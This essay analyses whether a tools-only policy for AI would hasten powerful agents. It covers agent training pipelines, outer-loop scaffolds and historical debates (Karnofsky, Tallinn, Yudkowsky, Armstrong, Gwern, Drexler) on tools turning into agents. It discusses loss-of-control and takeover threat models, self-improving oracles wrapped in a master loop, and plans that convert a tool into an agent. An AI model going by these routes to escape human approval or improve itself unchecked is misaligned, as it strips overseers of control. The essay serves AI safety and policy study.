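# Non-agentic AI as a means of building agentic AI

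## Tools, agents and how one can help build the other

Non-agentic AI, or tool AI, produces an answer, a prediction, a plan or a piece of code on request and leaves people to decide what to do with it. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action in response to the results of the last. Several proposals for making advanced AI safer rest on this difference. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the gravest dangers, including an irreversible loss of human control, come from systems that combine high intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. A law, an agreement or a company policy could also permit tools and forbid or limit agents (a tools-only rule).

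Developers build agents largely out of code and data, and a good tool can supply both. A rule that allows only non-agentic tools might therefore speed up the development of the agents its supporters want to avoid.

### One script, printed or run

A researcher who wants a small language model to get better at arithmetic might use a larger AI model as a tool. The researcher asks for help, and the larger model writes two hundred lines of training code and stops. The researcher reads the script, corrects a file path, runs it overnight, sees in the morning that the error rate has stopped falling, and asks a new question.

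The same model becomes part of an agent when a program gives it the goal, runs whatever script it writes, returns the resulting error rates and prompts it for a revision, repeating the cycle forty times. The combined system is an agent, although the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) have not changed. Holden Karnofsky made the same distinction in early writings quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his account, both kinds of program calculate the best action, but a tool displays it and an agent executes it.

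Not everyone uses the words this way. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. It looks for systems that can reach a goal without exact instructions, affect the world with little human involvement, and behave as if they had an objective. Engineers also use "tool" for any software that a model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator, which is easy to confuse with tool AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 of these software tools, treats them as setting the range of actions a system can take. The system's autonomy depends on how people configure it. A chatbot that looks up one web page before answering a question is still close to tool AI.

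"Non-agentic" also describes one end of a scale. Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. The researcher in the example could stay involved in the process by approving every run. If the researcher starts approving runs without thinking, the system is effectively an agent.

### How developers make an agent

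A present-day agent starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights until it predicts them well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues do not consider it goal-directed, because it is trained only to match the distribution of human text.

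A base model has also been trained on very few examples of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip company NVIDIA fills that gap with an extra training stage called midtraining. The model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments), mostly from whole software projects and the history of changes to them. About a tenth of the material consists of traces, which are logs of agents calling software, testing changes and recovering from failures. In one experiment, the team midtrained one version of a model with the traces and another without them, then gave both the same further training on worked examples. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. A model with no midtraining solved 59.7% of the bugs, compared with 60.5% after midtraining without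 traces and 63.5% after midtraining with them. Most of the gain therefore came from the tenth of the data that agents had produced. Developers in a world without agents would have no such logs and would need a substitute, perhaps recordings of people doing the same work.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and the learning algorithm makes the choices behind high scores more likely. For programming tasks, automated tests can determine the score. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), each task comes with a runnable copy of some software and two groups of tests, one that fails before the repair and one that already passes. Both groups must pass after the repair.

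In reinforcement learning, the way rewards are averaged affects how strongly an agent learns from each attempt. A common method compares attempts at the same task with their average. If one attempt earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0, the average is 1/2, so the algorithm strengthens the choices in the successful attempt by an amount proportional to 1 − 1/2 and weakens those in the failed attempt equally. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that a single attempt by an agent often reaches the training program in several pieces (2.4 on average in their coding runs). Suppose the successful attempt arrives in three pieces and the failed one in one. An average over pieces is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4. The algorithm now strengthens the choices in each successful piece half as much as before and weakens those in the failed piece one and a half times as much,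 even though the attempts and their rewards are the same. He and colleagues recommend averaging over whole attempts. With that and several similar choices settled, reinforcement learning on only 6,000 training examples raised a small open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

The last ingredient is the scaffold: ordinary software that gives the model memory, access to other programs and an outer loop. Stripped to its essentials, an outer loop looks like this:

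```
history = [goal]
while not finished(history):
    action = model(history)
    result = run(action)
    history = history + [action, result]
```

If the program prints the action and waits for a person instead of calling `run(action)`, the system returns to tool mode, with the person as the outer loop. Real scaffolds also summarise a history that has grown too long, start helper agents and recover from crashes.

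### Four routes from tool to agent

A tool could do some of the work in each of these stages. The most general help it could give is with AI research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a leading model into research and engineering, with engineering covering code, infrastructure and the supervision of training. A tool that finds a bug in the data pipeline, or predicts which of ten experiments will fail, speeds up this work whether the laboratory's next product is a translation system or an agent. It is therefore hard to stop tools from helping to build agents without giving up their help with AI research altogether.

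A tool can also design the training setup. The researcher asks for a reward function, or for a thousand practice tasks of rising difficulty, and gets back a short program or a list. That output is not agentic, but training with it may produce an agent. Singhal and colleagues already use a language model in a modest version of this role. It judges whether a proposed repair matches a bug report, and their pipeline filters its data accordingly. For KAT-Coder, an agent-driven pipeline does a much larger job of the same type, building the practice environments and their tests. Both are used in training coding agents, but a strict tools-only rule would allow only the language model judge, not the agent-driven pipeline.

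The agent's own code, meaning the scaffold and the software that connects it to training, is small. An entire training framework by He and colleagues takes up about 3,500 lines. *Orchard* (2026) presents a similarly thin layer of software. Its developers used it to train a compact model to operate websites from 400 example runs and 2,200 practice tasks, and the model succeeded on 74.1% of the tasks in one standard test. A tool can easily write a few thousand lines, but so can a handful of engineers, so the tool may save little time on the whole project.

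The remaining route needs no new model. The tool itself becomes the reasoning part of an agent once somebody adds an outer loop. Bengio and colleagues concede that this could happen to their own proposed system: a user could ask it again and again what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software execute the answers, and feed back the observations. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, write an agent's behaviour as a product that makes the point neatly:

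π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history so far, z is the internal reasoning and a is the external action. The first factor is the probability of the reasoning given the history, and the second is the probability of the action given both. A tool can supply all of the reasoning and even recommend an action, while the person or system that acts on its output supplies the second factor.

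He and colleagues gained 14.6 percentage points from reinforcement learning, which suggests that putting a loop around a model without such training leaves a lot of ability unused. Still, the outer loop differs in kind from the other routes. Help with research, training design or code reduces the work needed to get from today's systems to a stronger agent, but if a tool is already capable enough, adding a loop may be nearly all the work that is left.

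### Sooner than what?

The central question is whether a tools-only rule shortens the path to powerful agents, and the answer depends on the baseline. Because agents already exist, the comparison also needs a fixed level of ability, such as an agent that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Let T_none be the time people would need to build an agent at the fixed level with no AI help in research, T_tools the time with tools only, and T_free the time with both tools and agents.

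Tools shorten the path relative to a world without AI help if T_tools is less than T_none, which is true of any tool that saves researchers time on balance. The tools-only path is shorter than the path with unrestricted agents only if T_tools is less than T_free. That is hard to believe, because researchers in the unrestricted world have the same tools and can also use agents. It would take some indirect effect, such as a rule that drove so much money and talent into tools that they became far better than they would otherwise have been.

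The likely order is therefore T_free, then T_tools, then T_none, and what matters is where T_tools falls between the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that building powerful agents would take 4 years with help from agents, 6 with tools only and 12 with no AI help. Tools then halve the time compared with no AI help, while a tools-only rule adds two years compared with allowing agents. A good part of the disagreement about tool AI comes from people having different comparisons in mind. In this example, the tools-only rule achieves a quarter of the delay that a ban on all AI help would, (6 − 4)/(12 − 4). If T_tools were 11 years, it would achieve seven-eighths.

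If everybody obeyed a tools-only rule for ever, agents would never arrive and T_tools would have no meaning. The times therefore assume that somebody builds agents anyway, either in secret or after the rule lapses. Meanwhile, lawful work on tools may leave less and less for that person to do. If the rule held for ten years and then failed, agents could arrive very soon afterwards.

### Who did the work

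Measurements of how much AI helps research are hard to use for estimating T_tools, because most of that help, at least at the leading companies, now comes from agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Fortune (2026) reported that by the middle of that month the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents. A speed-up measured at either company is evidence about T_free. To use it as evidence about T_tools, someone would first have to work out how much of it would remain if people had to take every step themselves.

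Three questions help sort the cases above: what did the model output, who chose the next step, and who executed it?

| Case | What the model output | Who chose the next step | Who executed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a printed script | Training code | The researcher | The researcher |
| Same model in an outer loop | Training code and revisions | The model | The scaffold |
| Data filter of Singhal and colleagues | A verdict on each bug report and repair | People, who fixed the procedure in advance | Ordinary software |
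| Environment builder in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Practice environments and tests | Mostly agents | Agents |

The data filter shows why who chooses the steps and who carries them out must be separate questions. The model processes each record without human involvement, but it is still a tool because people designed the process and the model doesn't choose what happens next. A rule based only on whether a human carried out each step would classify it as an agent.

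Much everyday use falls between the rows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had about four exchanges, each setting off around ten actions, or about forty actions per session. In tool mode, a person would have to carry out all forty. The model could still supply what to write, but much of the time saved would be lost. The study covers all kinds of programming, not AI research in particular, and excludes sessions that run without a person present, where the human share of decisions is presumably lower.

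It can be hard to say who chose a step even when a person is nominally in charge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how well Claude picks the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, compared with a human researcher's choice. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. A model that suggests a step and then waits is a tool by any of the definitions above. But if its suggestions are usually better than the researcher's own, a sensible researcher will accept nearly all of them and do little more than carry them out. Tools that good would bring T_tools closer to T_free, and the remaining gap would depend mostly on how fast people can read and carry out instructions.

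## Arguments that a powerful tool leads quickly to agents

People were arguing about how easily a tool could become an agent long before strong versions of either existed. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can do any intellectual work a person can) safe before anybody built it. Karnofsky suspected that the safety problem might never come up, because programmers could build software that reports instead of acting. He debated the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the institute's side, by phone and then for six weeks by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*).

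Their emails contain early versions of most later arguments that a powerful tool leads quickly to agents. These arguments tend to mix claims about how hard it is to turn a tool into an agent with claims about who would do it and why. Enforcing a tools-only rule can change what people do, but it has little effect on how hard the conversion is.

### Google Maps for every problem

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The user names a destination, the program compares routes and displays the best one, and the user can rule out a road and ask again. The program does not drive the car. A "Google Maps AGI" would do the same for any goal at all. Karnofsky sketched the code, which in simplified form looks like this:

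```
value = understand(request)
scores = {}
for action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    scores[action] = value(outcome)
report(highest(scores))
```

The first line turns the user's request into a scoring rule. The loop predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and the last line displays the highest-scoring action. Only `predict` would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. The programmer fixes the data and the list of actions in advance, so the program doesn't gather information, rewrite its own code or act on the world. A year later, in a critique of the institute reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), Karnofsky stated the more general principle that wherever programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it, they can leave the execution out.

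Tallinn saw three possibilities for an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It might be unable to predict the effects of changes to its own code, and so not really be more powerful than its creators. It might predict those effects and make the changes, which could set off runaway self-improvement. Or, like the Google Maps AGI, it might be able to find improvements but never make them. Tallinn considered the third possibility unstable, because anybody could connect "a trivial 'master' program" that asks the oracle for an action, carries it out and asks again. In Tallinn's example, the master program keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. A different master program could ask for improvements to the oracle's code and install them.

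In the sketch above, the conversion takes little more than replacing `report` with `execute` and adding an outer loop. When Tallinn asked whether this was trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He doubted that a program limited to sending data could accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. Tallinn has since turned out to be right about the programming. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes how evaluators write "a small amount of code" to make a language model more like an agent.

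A good agent needs a capable tool as well as a loop, even if the loop is trivial to write. Tallinn assumed a tool that can foresee the consequences of nearly any action. Suppose instead that the tool gets each step of a job right with probability 0.95, and that the job takes forty steps, all of which must succeed. If errors are independent and the system cannot recover from them, it finishes the job with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 0.99 per step, the probability is about 67%. A modest improvement in the tool can therefore turn a bad agent into a useful one, so lawful work on tools would keep improving the agents that somebody could make from them. No rule can make the loop harder to write, so enforcement would have to control who can query the tool, and how.

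### Asking the tool for better code

Tallinn expected the owner of such a tool to ask it, before long, for improvements to its own source code. For a developer unconcerned about safety, this would be "by far the lowest hanging fruit". Rival owners would also feel pressure to sharpen their tools' predictions and to cut the time the tools spent waiting for the next human. And Tallinn, who had programmed for most of his life, expected AI projects to go through many drafts, with early versions helping to build later ones, much as developers use compilers to compile themselves. (A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Its developers can write a new version and have the old one translate it.)

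A compiler is a tool. A person decides to produce its successor and starts every run. The analogy therefore supports the claim that tools help people build better software, including better AI, but not the stronger claim that the process would run by itself.

Karnofsky doubted that self-improvement would come early enough to matter. A chess program can learn by trial and error because its programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole world. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers would need to understand and formalise general intelligence before they could tell a program which changes to its code made it more intelligent in general. People with that understanding could write the AGI themselves. So a program that writes AGI code better than people do is probably already an AGI, and its owner can put it to other uses.

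Karnofsky argued that even an AGI might struggle to improve itself. He expected its prediction algorithm to be a copy of the human one, running on better hardware. Evolution had developed that algorithm through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and a more intelligent program might not find a faster way to improve it. Tallinn replied that human thinking is a recent product of evolution and so probably far from optimal. He added that evolution had poor materials to work with and selected for the survival of genes rather than good reasoning, so a mind of a different type would find easy improvements. Karnofsky granted some of this and concluded that both outcomes had a substantial probability.

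The owner of a powerful tool could also choose not to build an agent with it. Somebody with a Google Maps AGI could use it directly to develop medical advances or superweapons, and Karnofsky thought that a week's lead over everyone else might be enough. Even a greedy owner would have reason to fear a program that had rewritten itself beyond recognition. Such an owner might instead run a limited loop that modifies the predictor, computes a plan, and stops to display the plan once it is good enough. In the 2012 critique, Karnofsky added that a self-improvement process could end after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.

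The argument about formalising intelligence has held up least well. Developers have no formal theory of general intelligence, but they don't need one to recognise an improvement. They measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or count how many software bugs it repairs, as Singhal and colleagues did to compare their training mixtures. A program far short of AGI can propose changes that pass such tests, and companies already use programs like this to help write AI code. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web.

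The point about trial and error has held up better. A tool can generate a thousand suggested changes in an afternoon, but somebody has to train models to find out which ones work, and a full pretraining run is slow and expensive. Even if Tallinn's easy improvements exist, they may take a long time to confirm.

Whether the owner of a powerful tool would decline to build an agent with it depends purely on incentives, and the leading companies have not declined. OpenAI made an automated researcher an explicit goal. A tools-only rule would require some of the restraint that Karnofsky expected owners to show voluntarily. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that if people in a race for power might launch unsafe agents to get ahead of rivals, the appropriate response was security measures to stop them.

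Karnofsky was willing to bet that development teams would use an emerging AGI in any way that seemed clearly safe, "such as asking it for ways to improve itself and considering them". This would be AI research in tool mode, so both men expected a powerful tool to help build its successor, but they disagreed about whether that successor would be an agent. Tallinn broke Karnofsky's position into three claims: the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another type. He put the probability that all three were true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky did not quite accept this summary, but he thought their differences were more about philosophy and human behavior than computer science.

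### What a strong planner has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, thought the sketch skipped a good deal of computer science. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky 2012) starts with the line that loops over every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and for harder problems a program has to search selectively and accept a good answer instead of the best one.

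Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves to solve, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. People found these solutions by studying the structure of the puzzle, inventing a new algorithm and running it on a cluster of computers, not by unaided thought. A planner that outperforms humanity on problems like this must be able to do original computer science and write its own code.

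If that is right, it is hard to defend Karnofsky's picture of a tool that can cure every disease but cannot improve a predictor. Developing a cure would require new algorithms, some of which would be useful in AI. The premise is about what the tool can do, so no rule changes it unless the rule also limits the ability of tools.

Writing a program is still different from running it. The cube researchers ran their code, looked at the results and tried again. A planner that did this for itself would choose actions and react to their results over many steps, even if everything happened inside a sealed computer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply noted that a system that writes programs for its own internal experiments seems both more effective and riskier than a chess program with a fixed search. A strict tools-only rule would require a person to start each experiment, which would be much slower,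 while a looser rule that let the system run its own experiments would allow something very close to an agent.

Yudkowsky also argued that tools and agents differ much less on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some representation of what the user wants. He compared doubting that a specialist in one could work on the other to doubting that an expert on selling oranges could sell bananas. Yudkowsky was defending the relevance of the institute's safety research, but the same overlap means that a laboratory that spends ten years building better world models for tools has also done much of the work for an agent, whether or not it intended to.

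Yudkowsky found little reassurance in human approval. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and the user might have no way of checking that the protein folds as predicted. The user would then be carrying out a plan without being able to judge it. Karnofsky had argued that practically all software can run as a tool, and usually does. Yudkowsky answered with examples of software that acts without human approval: computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their input and overlook the rest. Designers leave people out when consulting them is more trouble than their advice is worth, though a rule with penalties could change that.

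In the discussion below the reply, Karnofsky described how a laboratory might develop a powerful planner safely. The laboratory would have the program print a plan, let people question the plan and carry it out by other means, and repeat this until the program was reliable, "at which point more automation may be called for". The 2012 critique similarly allowed a tool more autonomy in collecting data once experience had shown that particular steps of human review were unnecessary. Tool mode here is a testing period, and success leads towards an agent. A tools-only rule would have to stop this process when the evidence for continuing looked strongest.

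### A plan that includes building the agent

A tool might also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, made this argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose an owner asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool is also one of the owner's resources, and may be the most capable of them. For many goals, the best plan will then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues them.

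The argument requires no hidden desire in the machine, despite Armstrong's title. Let P be the set of plans the owner can afford and V(p) the value of plan p. The tool returns

p* = the plan in P with the highest V(p).

If the plans in P include "run this system as an agent" and that plan has the highest value, the tool prints it. The recommendation could also be less explicit. Armstrong points out that a complicated plan could create an agent as a side effect, copy the software into another design, or arrange for the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

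One commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what the plan contains. The same commenter observed that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. That works because the set P contains only routes. Armstrong's argument does not apply to a narrow tool like this, whose options do not include agents. It applies much more strongly to a tool for AI research, because automating the staff's work is an obvious answer to the question of how to get more experiments done with the same staff.

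Armstrong claimed certainty only for a toy case and left open how far the argument extends to realistic ones. For it to hold, the tool must search widely enough to consider its own deployment, the agent must be the best use of resources, and a person must act on the advice. If the tool's scoring takes the law into account, an enforced rule would lower the value of the plan, because the owner would risk a penalty. The variant in which people follow all the advice could stay within the letter of the rule, and it would be hard to tell from an organisation with a very good adviser.

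### Competition and learning by acting

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern turns Tallinn's remark about idle time into a general economic argument. Customers seldom want information for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination. As software gets faster, waiting for a person to approve each step also takes up a larger share of the total time, which limits the overall speedup, as described by Amdahl's law.

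Chess offers a precedent for the argument. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs supplied the moves and the humans picked among them. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting human errors, even slips of the mouse, so human supervision had become a handicap. People may remain useful for longer in AI research, where success is harder to measure and a bad decision can take months to show.

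Not everyone accepts these claims about incentives. Eric Drexler, for example, expects narrow tools to win economically. In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked who had been right so far. One respondent was tempted to call it a draw, since AI systems had become much more general than Karnofsky's side had expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another predicted that development would move towards agents unless people coordinated to prevent it, and promised to admit being very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete five years later. The second respondent was proved right before the five years were up, as agents at Anthropic now work far more hours than employees do.

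That is good evidence of what happens without a rule, but it only weakly supports predictions about what would happen under one. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. Human chess tournaments, for example, ban computer help and survive because every player faces the same restriction. The ban also makes cheating more rewarding, since a player with a hidden computer would beat everyone who obeys. A tools-only rule would likewise remove the need to build agents just to keep up, but increase the reward for building one secretly.

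Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except answer. If T is the set of things a tool may do and E is the set of further actions open to an agent, then

max of V over T ∪ E ≥ max of V over T.

Having more options can't make the best one worse. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. The best option may also be no better, so the size of any improvement depends on how much acting helps a system learn.

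A program that chooses its own examples can sometimes learn from far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and each example tells it whether one number lies above or below the threshold. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get within a distance ε of the threshold. If it can choose the examples, it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) examples. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000.

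A tool would also need only ten questions if it printed requests such as "ask about 0.5 next" and a person looked up each answer and typed it in. Being able to act without a person matters more when learning takes millions of rounds. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. No person could have relayed all those moves. The trained program can still be used in tool mode, though, with a player reading its suggested move off a screen.

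Much of the rest of Gwern's evidence concerns choices inside a computation or a training run: which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to train on next. Gwern counts all of these as actions. A system that returns an answer and stops can benefit from nearly all of them, so a rule against autonomous action in the world would give up less intelligence than the essay suggests. The size of the loss depends on whether the rule also covers training. Gwern also acknowledges that methods that make such choices are harder to implement and can take far more computation, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

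### Where the intelligence comes from

By 2016, Karnofsky had moved some way towards Gwern's position. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning might make it "much easier and faster" to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, which undermined the hope that users could inspect a tool's reasoning. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but thought the approach more likely to be infeasible.

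Large language models made tools easier to build than agents. If agents had been easier, developers could have built them directly, and a rule allowing tools would have conceded little. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) offers an explanation for why tools were easier. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, and the strength belongs to the person and the machine together. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text can add to the intelligence of whoever uses it, whether a person or an agent. Such training can run for trillions of steps because the data already exist. A system that had to act and wait for a reward at each step could never take as many.

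Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot of that period went into the predictor, and the rest into a light "adapter" that made it useful. Barak did not dispute that agents are valuable, or that developers can make them from predictors by further training or even by prompting, but disagreed with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. If it comes mostly from prediction on static data, a tool can be intelligent without experience in acting.

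This supports both Gwern's opponents and Tallinn. Suppose that training the predictor takes an amount of computation C, and that adaptation accounts for a share s of the total. Adaptation then takes C × s/(1 − s), which is about a thousandth of C when s is 0.001. A tools-only rule that left predictors alone would therefore permit 99.9% of the computation that goes into an agent, and anybody who obtained a predictor could supply the remaining 0.1%. Barak concluded that the future was more likely to hold many agents with competing aims than a single dominant one, since they could all use the same predictor. He did not claim that this would be safer, and anybody enforcing a tools-only rule would have many possible violators to watch.

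The estimate is now dated. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came largely from a millionfold increase in pretraining, and developers then shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that all its gains over 18 months came from the later stages of training. If adaptation took half of the total computation, s would be 0.5 and adapting the predictor would take as much computation as training it.

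If reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, that supports Gwern's view of intelligence, but it also makes a tools-only rule easier to enforce. A violator who needs a second training run as large as the first has to obtain and hide the chips, which is much harder than adding a small adapter.

There are reasons not to give this argument too much weight. Much of the new reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length before answering, and a developer of tools could do that lawfully. The violator would then start from a stronger predictor and have less left to do. Reinforcement learning's share of training is also not certain to keep growing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more computation when answering typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.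 Developers could make such increases only because they started from a very low base. A small adapter can still improve a model substantially, as He and colleagues showed with a modest training run.

### Strong tools waiting for an agent

If agents get most of their ability from tools, the quality of the tools available to the first agents matters. In a 2024 argument, the danger is called a "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to exploit it. Language models became good at planning and forecasting while they remained poor agents, so the first system to pursue a goal of its own could consult them and be far more effective than its own abilities would allow. Earlier writers on AI risk had often expected weak agents to come first and improve gradually, so that people would meet incompetent agents before dangerous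 ones.

A further step in the argument is that tools can help a future agent more than they help people. Suppose, using invented scores, that people plan at level 10 and an early agent at level 3, and that each can use a tool's plan whenever it is better than their own. A tool at level 9 would raise the agent by 6 levels without helping people, and a tool at level 12 would raise the agent by 9 and people by 2. Even safety research could have this effect if it made tools more reliable planners, unless it also helped people understand or control the agents.

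The proposed remedy, the opposite of a tools-only rule, is for developers to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools that plan, so that agents arrive while the tools available to them are still weak. The reasoning is that people will build agents anyway, because machine-learning researchers love making things.

The engineering premise is sound, because an agent can query a model as easily as a person can. The scores are less convincing as evidence of how much people gain. A planner slightly worse than a human expert can still be very useful if it is cheap, answers in seconds and can work on a thousand problems at once. People could also use tools to study how to control agents before building them, as Karnofsky hoped in 2012. Speeding up agents certainly brings their dangers forward, in exchange for reducing a jump in ability that might otherwise come later.

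Part of the worry is also out of date, because companies now turn their best models into agents almost as soon as they have trained them, which leaves no large stock of planning ability that agents have yet to use. A tools-only rule could build up such a stock again. If tools kept improving for ten years while agents stayed illegal, and the rule then collapsed, the first new agents would have access to much better planners and forecasters, and people would have little recent experience of controlling anything similar. Strict enforcement weakens most of the arguments that rest on incentives, but this one gets stronger every year the rule holds and fails only if the rule is never broken.

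## Proposals to give AI research to non-agentic systems

Some researchers recommend using tools for AI research, rather than keeping tools away from it because they might shorten the path to agents. These researchers expect companies to automate AI research one way or another, and they think it would be safer for tools to do the work than for agents. Karnofsky's hope that people would use tools to study AI safety before building agents was an early form of this view. Later versions explain in much more detail how the research would work and why people could trust the results.

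### Research as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers can automate AI research one task at a time, without building the single self-rewriting program that many writers on AI risk have pictured. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything.

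The argument is that advances in AI will gradually allow people to automate and speed up every human task. Since the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, these advances will also speed up every part of AI research, including the work of automating it. Each improvement can then speed up the next without any self-improving agent, because the programs that do the work can stay unchanged while they help developers build better ones.

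When Drexler wrote, programs could already tune training settings, discover learning algorithms and find better network architectures. People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and he expected this to continue for some time. Even so, narrow automation would let researchers test their own ideas much faster.

Drexler calls the endpoint comprehensive AI services. A service is a task done for a client, such as translating a document, and the services would include developing new services. Drexler also uses translation to illustrate how a very capable system can be safe. A translation program might have more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Training it harder for quality and speed would leave less computation for anything else.

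Drexler also points out that in the usual story of a runaway AI, a program becomes good at improving AI before it becomes capable enough to seize power. Developers would naturally use the first ability in their ordinary research before the second existed. Combining the whole research process into one autonomous agent would be extra work with no obvious benefit, since the agent would have to do everything that the separate services do.

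Drexler thinks human supervision need not slow this research down much. New algorithms and architectures have no effect on the world until somebody applies them, so people could let basic research run quickly and concentrate on supervising the applications. But a system that ran this research by itself would be an agent, even inside a sealed computer.

Drexler's services include "stable, task-oriented AI agents", but Drexler expects people to do without agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. The coding agents that now do much of the work at AI companies fit the description of a service fairly well, since they work on assigned tasks. Drexler's account is a weaker argument for a strict tools-only rule than it first appears, because some of the speed comes from steps done by agents, which such a rule would return to people.

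### Agents in a prepared world

Drexler raises the objection that a collection of services that can develop any AI system can also develop a dangerous agent, and he accepts most of it. He grants that the services would lower the barriers to building a self-modifying agent, that there is "no bright line" between the safe systems and the unsafe ones, and that somebody will probably build the unsafe type unless others actively prevent it.

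One reply is that armies and companies want particular results, such as a better aircraft or a cheaper drug, and if they can order those results as services, a self-modifying agent with goals of its own offers them little more. This seems too optimistic, because somebody who wants to be rich has an obvious use for an agent with the open-ended goal of making money, while a list of services still leaves them to work out which ones to order. Drexler concedes that money-maximising agents would be a particularly difficult problem. Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to select for more autonomous systems. The spread of agents since 2019 supports this expectation, at least for agents with assigned tasks.

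Drexler's better reply is that such agents would arrive after people had already used superintelligent services to protect themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about an AI with "superpowers", meaning abilities far beyond those of everyone else combined. An agent brilliant at designing weapons has no superpower in this sense if its opponents have services equally brilliant at designing defences.

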